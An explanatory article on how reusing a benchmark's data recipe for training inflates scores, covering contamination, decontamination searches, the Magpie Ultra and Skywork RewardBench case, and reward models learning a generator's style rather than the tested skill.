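# When a benchmark's data recipe is reused to make training data

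## What a benchmark recipe is and what a score is meant to show

An AI benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, choose between training runs and support public claims about what a model can do. GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. A model's score is the share of problems where its final answer matches the reference answer, and people usually treat the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

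*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 43.3% contained items their makers had written by hand, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% contained items from a language model. Many benchmarks mixed these sources. A benchmark's recipe is the method its makers follow to turn an idea about a skill into a file of scored questions, whatever sources they use. Once they publish the recipe, other people can follow it, and some use it to make training data. Scores can then rise without anyone copying a test item, and they can overstate how much of the skill the models have gained.

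### The parts of a recipe

Suppose a team wants to test whether a model can ignore irrelevant information. One of its test items is: "A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each. The oven is 9 years old. How many rolls are there?" The right answer is 24. The team used six parts of the benchmark's recipe to create and score this item.

| Part | What it does | In the baker item |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt source | Supplies the raw material | A list of everyday jobs, including "baker" |
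| Generator | Writes the items, or the answers to compare | A language model |
| Instructions or templates | Fix what the generator writes | "Write a multiplication problem about this job. Before the question, add a sentence with a number nobody needs." |
| Filter | Removes unsuitable items | A small model tries each problem ten times, and the team drops any problem it always solves |
| Labelling rule | Fixes the right answer | A program multiplies the two numbers in the first sentence |
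| Grader | Scores a response | A program compares the last number in the response with 24 |

The generator can be a language model, a simple program, or a group of people such as exam authors or paid crowdworkers.

For example, *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used a recipe to rebuild two reading-comprehension tests: CondaQA, on negation, and DROP, on quantities. Crowdworkers wrote the original questions. The rebuilt versions kept the Wikipedia passages as the prompt source but used GPT-4 Turbo as the generator. It wrote eight candidate questions for each passage, and the recipe kept the first one to pass a series of filters, each of which was another call to a language model. The DROP filters checked, among other things, that a question drew on more than one part of the passage and needed no outside knowledge. One author then judged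 samples by hand and found 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid under the original guidelines.

The rebuilt tests cost a fraction of what the originals did, but they were easier for models and ranked them differently. Both versions targeted the same skill, so these differences came from how the items were made.

Every part of a recipe leaves regularities in the items that have nothing to do with the skill being tested. In the baker benchmark, the spare number always comes just before the question. If a language model writes five thousand such problems, it may also make the spare number the age of something nearly every time. Human authors leave regularities too. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, uses numbers chosen to suit hand arithmetic, so a score on its problems would not predict how well a model handles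 larger numbers.

### From a score to a claim about a skill

A score measures how well a model answered particular items, but people use it to make claims about a skill. Those claims depend on two inferences.

The first inference is ordinary sampling, from the items on the test to all the items the recipe could have produced. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 independently drawn items correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, and a longer test reduces it. The second inference is from the recipe's possible items to the skill itself, including on problems that other people write in other ways. A longer test doesn't strengthen this inference, because even a million baker problems would still have the spare number in the same place.

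Validity is the evidence and argument that justify reading a score as a claim about a skill. The idea comes from psychological testing. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of a score's meaning, not of the test itself, and that whether a score keeps its meaning across different groups of test-takers is an empirical question that always remains open. This matters for benchmarks because the models taking the test change even when the items don't, so an interpretation of scores that was sound for last year's models may be wrong for newer ones.

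Two kinds of validity recur in the literature. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the abstract trait (the "construct") that a test targets, such as reasoning. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance elsewhere, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines for AI systems as performance in real-world deployment. A benchmark's scores can support one interpretation well and another poorly. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about using its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning".

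Benchmark makers often give little evidence that their scores show what they are meant to show. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review by Bean and colleagues offered any evidence of construct validity. Scores also seem to depend partly on how a benchmark works. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to study when two benchmarks rank models alike. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Score format is only one part of a recipe, and agreement between rankings is indirect evidence. But if two tests of different skills agree because they share a format, their scores partly measure that format.

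### Copies, near-copies and new items from the same recipe

Training data can weaken the claim behind a benchmark score in three ways, which are harder to detect the less directly they involve the test items.

The crudest problem is *item contamination*, in which the training data contains test items or close copies of them, so a model can answer from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model. Given a few solved examples and one problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the model answered and then went on to write out the next problems in the test set with their reference solutions, including a typo in the original. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way. When the investigators gave zero credit for every reproduced item across 20 benchmarks, the model's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last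 of the four models they compared.

A near-copy of a test item keeps its substance but changes its wording, language or numbers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training example as a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in a harder set from the CodeForces contests. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

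The same researchers also trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the other half, whose items had no duplicates in the training set. Accuracy did not change on a related set of detective puzzles, but this comparison is weak because the model scored near chance on them throughout. Memory of particular items cannot explain the gain on the other half of MuSR. The model had learned something that MuSR items have in common, which may or may not be reasoning.

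In the subtlest case, the training data contain no version of any test item, only new items from the same recipe. Someone runs the baker recipe again with a plumber, a florist and a bus driver, and trains on the results. The usual rule forbids training on the test set, and developers enforce it by decontamination, which means removing training examples that overlap with test items. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common methods, which search for shared runs of words or shared strings of around 50 characters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its models, describes a pipeline that also looks for paraphrases, translations and other derived samples, and uses a language model to confirm each match. The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. The plumber problem should pass all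 of these checks, and by their standards rightly, because it is a different problem. Machine learning researchers have long considered it fair to train on one sample from a distribution and test on another, and GSM8K itself comes with a training set.

Training on copied test items spoils the sampling inference, because performance on those items no longer resembles performance on the recipe's other items. Training on new items from the recipe leaves that inference intact, since the model is good at whatever the recipe produces, but it weakens the inference from the recipe to the skill. A model that solved baker problems before anyone trained on them had probably learned to tell relevant information from irrelevant, whereas a model trained on them may have learned to skip the sentence before the question. Messick calls this kind of problem "construct-irrelevant easiness", which arises when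 clues in the format, or familiar material, let some test-takers answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the trait. One of his examples is a sight-reading test in music where the performer has already practiced the piece.

*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) isolates the effect in an experiment. Han trained a language model on synthetic examples of Korean regional dialects, produced by rules that inserted regional marker words into standard sentences. One family of benchmark scores counted marker words in the model's output, and the rules could insert every word on the scoring list. No test sentences were in the training data. On one of these scores, the best synthetic dataset achieved 119.3% of the gain from real dialect data, which Han took as a sign of a broken measurement. Han then withheld a fifth of the marker types from the rules,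 retrained on the same number of examples and scored the model on the withheld markers. The synthetic data now achieved 8.1% of the real-data gain in "dialectness", the density of marker words, compared with 91.8% when the rules had the full list. Three measures that did not depend on the list did not fall.

Han's training data and benchmark shared only one ingredient of a recipe, and the experiment used one base model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about other benchmarks. The experiment does show that inflation and real learning can occur together. On the independent measures, the best synthetic dataset still produced 63.7% of the gain from real data in comprehension and 91.2% in identifying regions.

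Training on data made with a benchmark's recipe can improve the skill as well as the score, just as practice problems can teach people. *Recipe overfitting* is a gain on one recipe's items that does not carry over to items that test the same skill but come from another recipe. How much of a gain is overfitting has to be tested, and cannot be determined from the benchmark's score alone. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a broader term, "benchmaxxing", for all optimisation toward a benchmark without using its test items, including training on data from the same distribution, tuning to the answer format and guessing what a grader rewards.

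### Reward models and preference pairs

Several of the best-documented cases concern reward models. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its answers. It learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a better answer ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). For the baker item the chosen answer might be 24 and the rejected one 33, which adds the age of the oven. In the standard design, which Lambert sets out, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the probability that the chosen answer wins is

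P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log P over all pairs, where P is the probability it assigns to the chosen answer being the better one. P depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The model can therefore lower the loss by using any feature that reliably separates chosen from rejected answers, even if that feature is unrelated to quality. Benchmarks such as LLMBar and RewardBench consist of the same kind of pair, and a reward model passes an item when it scores the chosen answer higher. A recipe for making these test items can therefore be used unchanged to make training data.

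### Why recipes are public and why people train on them

Publishing a benchmark's recipe lets other people reproduce the benchmark and scrutinise it. Sometimes the recipe is all its makers can share. The licence on Han's Korean data forbids redistribution, so Han released hashed item identifiers and scoring code, and other licence holders can rebuild the same 1,000 items from their own copies of the data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without the individual items and results, outsiders cannot tell what drives performance on a benchmark, and claims based on its scores are unjustified. Seeing the instructions and filters behind the items also helps outsiders scrutinise a benchmark. For example, a reader who knows the baker template can quickly spot the problem with the spare number.

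A published recipe also makes a benchmark easy to extend. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic bibliographic records, points out that its system can generate new records after a future model's training cutoff. The paper cautions that this protects against direct overlap with training data but does not remove biases that come from the source of the records.

The same properties make a recipe good for testing and for training. Developers want examples that current models often get wrong and whose right answers they know without paying an expert for each one. A good test recipe has a filter that selects difficult examples and a labelling rule that determines the answers. If the grader is a program, developers can use it directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. IFEval, which tests models on instructions that code can check, has this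 kind of grader.

A company can train on benchmark data without acting in bad faith. Lambert observes that the training sets of popular benchmarks contain very high-quality data, and that such data is a major limiting factor in building models. Lambert adds that a company that doesn't track a given benchmark could sensibly train even on its evaluation set. Other people may still run that benchmark on the company's model, usually without knowing what it was trained on.

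## Tracing whether a benchmark's recipe has entered training

A reader can check whether a model was trained on data made with a benchmark's recipe by reading the training report, tracing each dataset back to the datasets it was built from, identifying the model that wrote the data, searching the data for overlap with the test items, and noting what the developer has not disclosed. Documents can show that a recipe was reused, but an overlap search, the check developers report most often, can find only reused items.

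### Reading the training report

Sometimes a developer announces the reuse, as Nvidia did when it built training prompts for Nemotron-4 from IFEval's constraints. More often the reader has to compare the benchmark's paper with the training report. The paper usually gives the benchmark's prompt sources, categories and template wording, and some of these may also appear in the report.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give enough detail to compare their training data with a benchmark. They trained several models by reinforcement learning on about 13,000 prompts. About 5,000 of these came from VerInstruct, a collection of prompts with constraints that code can check. According to the appendix, about 31% of the constraints require the response to contain certain text, 22% set the number of paragraphs and 18% fix how the response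 begins. IFEval, one of the benchmarks they used to test the models, scores constraints of the same general kind, so the models had already been trained on IFEval's type of task.

A category shared with IFEval doesn't show that anyone copied its recipe. A program can check only a limited number of things about a text, so two teams that list them independently will end up with similar lists. Shared wording or a shared prompt source is much stronger evidence. Finding no overlap is also only weak evidence that the recipe wasn't reused, because a report may give little more than a dataset's name.

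### Following datasets to their sources

A benchmark's name is still useful, because developers rarely build post-training data from scratch. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 83 widely used post-training datasets. Language-model agents read each dataset's documentation, papers, code repositories and blog posts to identify the datasets it drew on. For each link, the agents recorded the kind of derivation, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence, and people reviewed the doubtful links. The agents then repeated the search on every source they had found, which produced a graph of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. The benchmarks MATH and GSM8K were among the most reused sources in mathematics, with 19 datasets drawing directly on MATH and 14 on GSM8K.

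Contamination can pass through several of these links. Caco-1.3M, a set of reasoning problems, contains 37.95% of the problems in the benchmark Omni-MATH, even though the benchmark was not added directly. The problems came from two datasets used to build Caco-1.3M, DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified, which had both included Omni-MATH. *OpenDataArena* (2025) documents a similar entry point in programming, where DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset includes a version of the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and warns that developers often treat contaminated datasets as high-quality seeds for new ones.

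Tracing a dataset's ancestry has a big advantage over text search because a documented link to the source remains even if someone has reworded every problem. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) lists datasets derived from benchmarks as one way test data can reach a model without an exact string match.

But the links exist only where people have written them down, and Li and colleagues point out that their system can't recover a source that a dataset's creators forgot to mention or chose to hide. A more important gap for recipes is that the graph records only which datasets supplied data to which others. If someone reads the baker benchmark's paper and uses its method to generate problems about plumbers and florists, they take none of its data, so the new dataset may have no link to the benchmark. To catch this, an investigator has to read how each ancestor dataset was made and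 compare that method with the benchmark's recipe.

### Identifying the generator

For synthetic data, the investigator needs to know which model wrote the prompts, which wrote the answers and who or what labelled them. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) sets a good example. It describes a set of about 80,000 preference pairs for training reward models, and lists the source of the answers and the judge that ranked them for each of the set's seven component datasets. For instance, the answers in one component, OffsetBias, came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

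If the same model generated the training data and the benchmark, they probably share its style. That model may also have been trained on the benchmark, in which case test material can end up in any dataset it generates. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing the exact questions from a training set doesn't end contamination, because synthetic data and samples distilled from another model may still point toward the answers. A developer that is careful with its own data can therefore still introduce contamination by training on the output of another company's model.

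Once an investigator knows which model generated the data, the next step is to check what that model was trained on. Most companies don't publish this, so outsiders usually have to infer the model's exposure to a benchmark from its output.

### Searching for shared runs of words

When the training data are public, or when the developer does the checking, the usual next step is to search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. With n = 8, the procedure is:

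1. Remove capitals and punctuation from each test item and cut it into every possible run of eight words.
2. Store those runs in an index.
3. Cut each training document in the same way and look up its runs.
4. Remove the document if it shares enough runs with a test item.

The baker item from the previous section, "A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each. The oven is 9 years old. How many rolls are there?", has 20 words and so 13 runs of eight. The first is "a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls" and the second is "baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each". Here is how three training texts compare with it:

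| Training text | Longest shared run | 8-word filter |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that quotes the item | 20 words | Finds it |
| "A baker fills 5 trays with 8 rolls each. The oven is 7 years old. How many rolls are there?" | 7 words ("years old how many rolls are there") | Misses it |
| "A plumber fits 5 sinks with 3 pipes each. The van is 12 years old. How many pipes are there?" | 4 words ("years old how many") | Misses it |

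Changing three numbers was enough to get the second baker problem past the filter, though a 7-word filter would have found it. To find the plumber problem, a developer would have to set n to four and throw out every text in which an age comes just before the words "how many". Even then, the filter would only be matching a stock phrase. It couldn't detect the pattern a model could exploit, which is the position of the spare number, because that isn't a run of words. Some benchmark makers put unique markers called canary strings in their files to help others filter them out, but a newly generated item doesn't contain one.

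Overlap searches find real leaks. Lambert describes how the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, searched popular public datasets for runs of eight words that also appeared in their test prompts. UltraFeedback overlapped with TruthfulQA, Evol-CodeAlpaca with HumanEval, NuminaMath with MATH, and WildChat with several safety evaluations. Anyone who used one of these datasets without checking it would have used the leaked material too.

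A clean result is much weaker evidence, partly because the filters miss so much. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the training report for a group of open models, describes a search for matching 8-word runs that gives rare runs more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short items. The report states that this search will not find paraphrased or translated items. Even combined, the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested removed only 10.87% of the semantic duplicates for CodeForces and 0.57% of those for MBPP.

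A developer can also run a filter and still miss exact copies. The same researchers found that the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had run decontamination on its data and reported ZebraLogic scores. It has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the error only because the team publishes its training data.

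Searching by meaning catches more. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings, numerical representations that place similar texts close together, to find candidate pairs, then asked a language model which were semantic duplicates. A model used this way might well flag the plumber problem, since it requires the same multiplication as the baker item. It would be unlikely to flag two preference pairs on different subjects whose rejected answers share a characteristic flaw.

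### When developers leave the template in

Some developers decide not to remove material that only resembles a benchmark. Weng and colleagues compared their training prompts with five benchmarks and state that they removed only likely "instance-level" overlaps, meaning copies of particular items, and kept prompts that shared a task type or template. They dropped a prompt if it matched a test prompt exactly after light normalisation, or if the two shared enough word runs and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a named person. These rules removed 27 of 12,999 prompts, of which 12 matched WritingBench and 15 matched Creative Writing v3. None matched IFEval or IFBench, another test of checkable instructions.

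This policy is reasonable because a filter that discarded every prompt with a paragraph limit would discard much of the material for teaching a model to respect paragraph limits. The researchers also worried about flagging long writing prompts that share only generic academic phrases. But under this policy, a count of zero for IFEval doesn't show whether the recipe entered training. After training, the weakest model they tested improved from 57.1% to 69.2% on IFEval. Given the decontamination table, copied prompts are unlikely to explain that gain, but the table doesn't show how much of it came from practice on IFEval's kind of constraint and would disappear on other kinds of instructions.

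### The Magpie Ultra episode

The best-documented case of contamination through a generator began with a dataset that nobody thought needed checking. In 2024 Skywork AI released the preference set described by Liu and colleagues and two reward models trained on it. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench. About a third of the preference set, 27,785 of 81,973 pairs, came from a synthetic dataset called Magpie Ultra.

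The Magpie method uses a chat model to write its own prompts. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. Magpie supplies only the marker, and the model generates the kind of message it has learned should follow. The model then writes several answers to that message. In the version Skywork used, a reward model called ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected answers. Magpie Ultra used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct as its generator.

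RewardBench's maintainers told Skywork that about 5,000 of the Magpie Ultra prompts might overlap with the benchmark. An overlap would be surprising because no person or document supplies the prompts in this recipe; Llama generates them from an empty user turn. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Lambert, posting on GitHub as natolambert, wrote, "I would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated." Lambert thought the most likely explanation was that Meta had trained Llama on some of the prompts, in which case the model would have reproduced messages it had seen in training.

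Some matches were plainly copies, including a long prompt for a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Others may not have been, because Lambert's script flagged any training prompt that shared as few as seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt. Of the 673 matched RewardBench prompts, 233 were mathematics problems and 297 were programming problems in six languages, and stock phrases are common in both.

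The overlap also doesn't show that Meta trained on RewardBench. Some RewardBench items come from LLMBar, and some LLMBar prompts come from popular training sets such as Alpaca. A model trained on Alpaca could reproduce those prompts without having seen either benchmark. Lambert cautioned that the origin of each prompt needed more work, and Liu and colleagues call the root cause unclear.

Skywork then removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and released the result as version 0.2. Liu and colleagues ran the maintainers' script on both versions and on two other popular preference sets:

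| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K v0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K v0.2 | 460 | 445 |

Preference 700K, which other developers had used to train models on the same leaderboard, overlapped with more of RewardBench than Skywork's data did. The right-hand column makes Skywork's cleaning look more complete than it was. The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 of the 673 RewardBench prompts still had a match somewhere in the data, because Skywork had cleaned only the Magpie Ultra portion. Liu and colleagues thought the remaining matches were probably benign.

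When Skywork retrained both reward models on version 0.2, the 27-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 92.5 to 93.1. Removing every remaining match as well made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues therefore doubted that the overlap was contamination in the usual sense, and suggested that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's.

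The result is fairly good evidence that the shared prompts had not inflated the average. Most of the matches were in mathematics and programming, which make up RewardBench's Reasoning category, and the larger model's Reasoning score rose from 96.1 to 98.1 after the cleaning. The overlap might also have had little effect because the Magpie Ultra pairs contained some of the benchmark's prompts but not the answers that reward models have to compare in the benchmark. Llama generated the answers in the Magpie Ultra pairs, and ArmoRM ranked them.

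The evidence is limited even on this point. Half a point is a small change, the paper gives one score per model and dataset version, and the retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop. The category scores also didn't all change in the same direction. On Chat Hard, which contains the adversarial pairs, the larger model's score fell from 91.4 to 89.9 while the smaller model's rose from 87.3 to 88.4.

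The result also doesn't show that the models were free of recipe overfitting. Version 0.2 kept the other ingredients, including OffsetBias, and most of the Llama-written pairs. The two versions differed in how many prompts shared words with RewardBench, so comparing them can't show what the models learned from data that resembled RewardBench in other ways. In Skywork's later work, the larger model scored 96.8 after further selection of the training pairs, and Liu and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

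### Asking what the developer has not disclosed

Investigators could examine the Magpie Ultra overlap in detail because Skywork had published its data. Skywork did not publish the data for its next series, Skywork-Reward-V2, whose flagship model trained on 40 million preference pairs and beat earlier reward models on many benchmarks. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) considered several explanations for these results, including skilful selection of training data, contamination and some interaction with the base model. Wang concluded that there was no straightforward way to choose between them without the data.

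Wang found an indirect test. One part of JudgeBench, a benchmark for models that judge answers, consists of 154 pairs built on multiple-choice questions. Every prompt in this part includes an instruction to repeat the letter of the final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". The instruction doesn't affect which answer is correct. Wang deleted it from the prompts, along with the repeated letters in the answers, and scored five Skywork models again. Four of them lost between 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. The flagship fell by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, and scored below another Skywork model that had the same base model and less training data.

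The flagship evidently relied on the template more than the others did. Training on JudgeBench items or on new items from its recipe could explain this, but so could training on unrelated data that used the same instruction. The sample is also small, and the flagship's extra loss amounts to about a dozen pairs. Zhilin Wang calls the design imperfect and says gaming of the benchmark is possible but not established.

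Lambert is similarly cautious about benchmarks that slightly alter the original questions to expose models trained on them, because a model whose scores vary a lot on the altered questions may have been trained for a particular format, which is hard to distinguish from contamination. Detectors that look for signs of memorised test items in a model's behaviour are no substitute for the data either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found them unreliable on models trained to reason step by step, in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*.

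It therefore helps to ask a developer which datasets and generators it used at each stage of training and which benchmarks its overlap search covered. It also helps to ask what counted as a match and whether the developer removed similar templates or only copied items. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, scanned its data against 208 benchmarks but removed the matches for only the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who runs one of the other 190 on these models can't assume that that benchmark's items are absent from the training data.

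Developers currently lose little by refusing to disclose their training data. After the Magpie Ultra discovery, RewardBench's maintainers flagged every model on the leaderboard that they knew had trained on Skywork's set. Zhilin Wang points out that this gives developers a reason to hide their data, because only those who disclose it can be flagged. If a model's data is undisclosed, the lack of a flag means only that nobody could check.

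## How a model learns a generator's style instead of the skill

Tracing can show that a model was trained on data from a benchmark's recipe, but not what it learned. The model may have improved at the skill, but it may also have learned the *generator style*, meaning patterns of wording, length, format or error type that come from whoever wrote the items rather than from the skill being tested. The risk is high for preference pairs, because their makers need thousands of wrong answers that look right, and a strong language model is a convenient source of them.

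### What a rule that reads only style can score

Suppose each pair in a benchmark has one answer from a strong writer with a polished style and one from a weak writer who is plainer. The makers want tempting wrong answers, so they usually ask the strong writer for something fluent but false and take a correct answer from the weak one. As a result, the strong writer produced 90% of the rejected answers. (This example uses invented numbers throughout.)

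A rule that ignores the question and always picks the plainer answer scores 90% on this benchmark. The same rule would score 50% if each writer had produced half of the rejected answers, and 10% if the strong writer had produced only 10% of them.

Real reward models use some skill as well as style. One might identify the right answer in 60% of pairs, regardless of who wrote them, and choose at random in the rest. It would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. After training on new pairs from the recipe, it still chooses on merit in only the same 60%, but it now uses style to choose in the others.

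| Share of rejected answers from the strong writer | Style rule alone | Reward model before training | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the benchmark) | 90% | 80% | 96% |
| 50% (balanced) | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% (reversed) | 10% | 80% | 64% |

Training raises the benchmark score by 16 points without improving the skill. The score doesn't change on the balanced set and falls on the reversed set.

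The training objective helps explain why a model would learn the style. A reward model's loss is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability it assigns to the chosen answer being better. If the model can't distinguish better answers from worse ones, P is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If it learns only to lower the scores of polished answers by the best fixed amount, P becomes 0.9 in the 90% of pairs where the rejected answer is the polished one, and 0.1 in the rest. The loss falls to −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33, so this one feature removes more than half of it.

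The style cue also weakens the signal for learning the skill. Each pair changes the reward model in proportion to 1 − P, which starts at 0.5 for every pair. Once the model has learned the style cue, 1 − P is 0.1 where style gives the right answer and 0.9 where it gives the wrong one, for an average of 0.18. The training signal for a feature that always favours the correct answer has therefore shrunk by almost two-thirds. If the strong writer had produced 99% of the rejected answers, the average would fall to about 0.02. Whichever useful cue is easiest to learn has an advantage. That cue is often style, since a few words can reveal it, whereas checking the baker's total means multiplying 4 by 6 and ignoring the age of the oven.

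Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, deliberately trained a shortcut of this kind into AI agents that choose products, hotels or papers from search results. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs. When one website supplied the better item in most training pairs, the agents learned to prefer that website. Balancing the pairs could reduce an existing preference. A website's name is a much simpler cue than a writing style, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it would be for style.

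*More is Less* (2025) reports a result consistent with this explanation. Some of its preference pairs combined a model's own answer with one from a person or another model. Training loss fell quickly on these pairs, but the resulting models were worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) than models trained only on their own answers. Safety suffered especially when the chosen answers came from a stronger model. The paper suggests that the models had exploited superficial patterns, though the fast drop in loss is only indirect evidence of that.

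Earlier language tests also had such cues, both when crowdworkers wrote the items, as in SNLI, and when a language model wrote the wrong answers, as in SWAG. The source of the rejected answers therefore matters in any set of preference pairs, including OffsetBias.

### Four things a model can pick up

Surface style is only one of the regularities in a recipe. The baker benchmark could teach a model at least four things besides how to ignore irrelevant information:

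| What the model picks up | How it might arise in the baker benchmark | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Surface style | Rejected answers are longer and more polished | Scores change when someone rewords the answers but keeps their content |
| The generator's typical planted errors | When told to be wrong, the generator nearly always adds the oven's age and gets 33 | The model rejects 33 but accepts 28, an ordinary slip in multiplication |
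| A narrow range of topics and templates | The spare number always comes just before the question | Scores hold up for plumbers and florists but fall when the spare number moves |
| Quirks of the filter, answer key or grader | The grader reads only the last number in a response | Scores change when another grader marks the same responses, or the model agrees with the key where the key is wrong |

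These can overlap, and one symptom can have several causes. For example, rewording an answer may also remove a phrase that the grader relies on.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) roughly measures how much some of these matter, though in models that had not trained on the recipe. Seven models each wrote one benchmark for mathematics and one for language understanding. The researchers divided each model's score on its own benchmark by the average score of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio with the equivalent ratio on a benchmark written by people. Models had an average advantage of 0.103 on their own mathematics benchmarks and 0.058 on their own language benchmarks.

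The researchers then let a model supply one part of the benchmark at a time. In mathematics, rewording human questions gave a model an advantage of 0.021, choosing the questions gave it 0.025, and writing the answer key gave it 0.092. (In the test of question choice, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced the human editors and annotators.) The order was the same in language understanding. The three figures add up to more than the total advantage, so the effects can't be fully separate. The answer key probably matters so much because models repeat their mistakes. A model that wrongly puts 33 in the key is likely to answer 33 when tested, and the benchmark then counts the mistake as correct.

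Style had the smallest effect in this experiment, but it could matter much more for a reward model. The wording of a mathematics question doesn't normally reveal the answer, but a reward model could learn to identify rejected answers by their wording.

A generator can also produce a narrow range of items despite instructions to vary them. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, for translation into English. They told the models to vary the topic, length and style, but texts by the same model on different topics were more similar to each other than to the other models' texts, and 22.3% of Gemini's were highly repetitive.

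Each model ranked itself first overall when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations. When an independent metric did the grading, models still had some advantage on their own texts, but it was smaller on the 50 most varied texts than on the 50 most alike. The advantage largely disappeared when the models wrote the texts in English. A generator's style may therefore show most strongly where it works near the limit of its ability, which is also where benchmark makers look for difficult items.

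### Valid items that were easier

Generated items can pass a validity check and still be narrower or easier than human ones. When Gill and colleagues rebuilt CondaQA and DROP with GPT-4 Turbo, they asked 16 researchers and doctoral students in language technology to compare the generated questions and edits with the human originals. Edits are small changes to a passage or question that test whether a model notices the difference. The reviewers often preferred the generated versions because they followed the guidelines more closely, but they preferred the human edits that added a reasoning step to DROP questions.

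The researchers then tested five models on both versions. They used only generated items that one author had judged valid and whose answers at least two of three annotators agreed on. Invalid or ambiguous questions are therefore unlikely to explain the results. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely an answer's words match the reference.

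| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. The main exception was Llama's drop from 51.2% to 36.4% on a stricter CondaQA measure, which gives credit only if a model answers a question correctly for the original passage and all of its edited versions.

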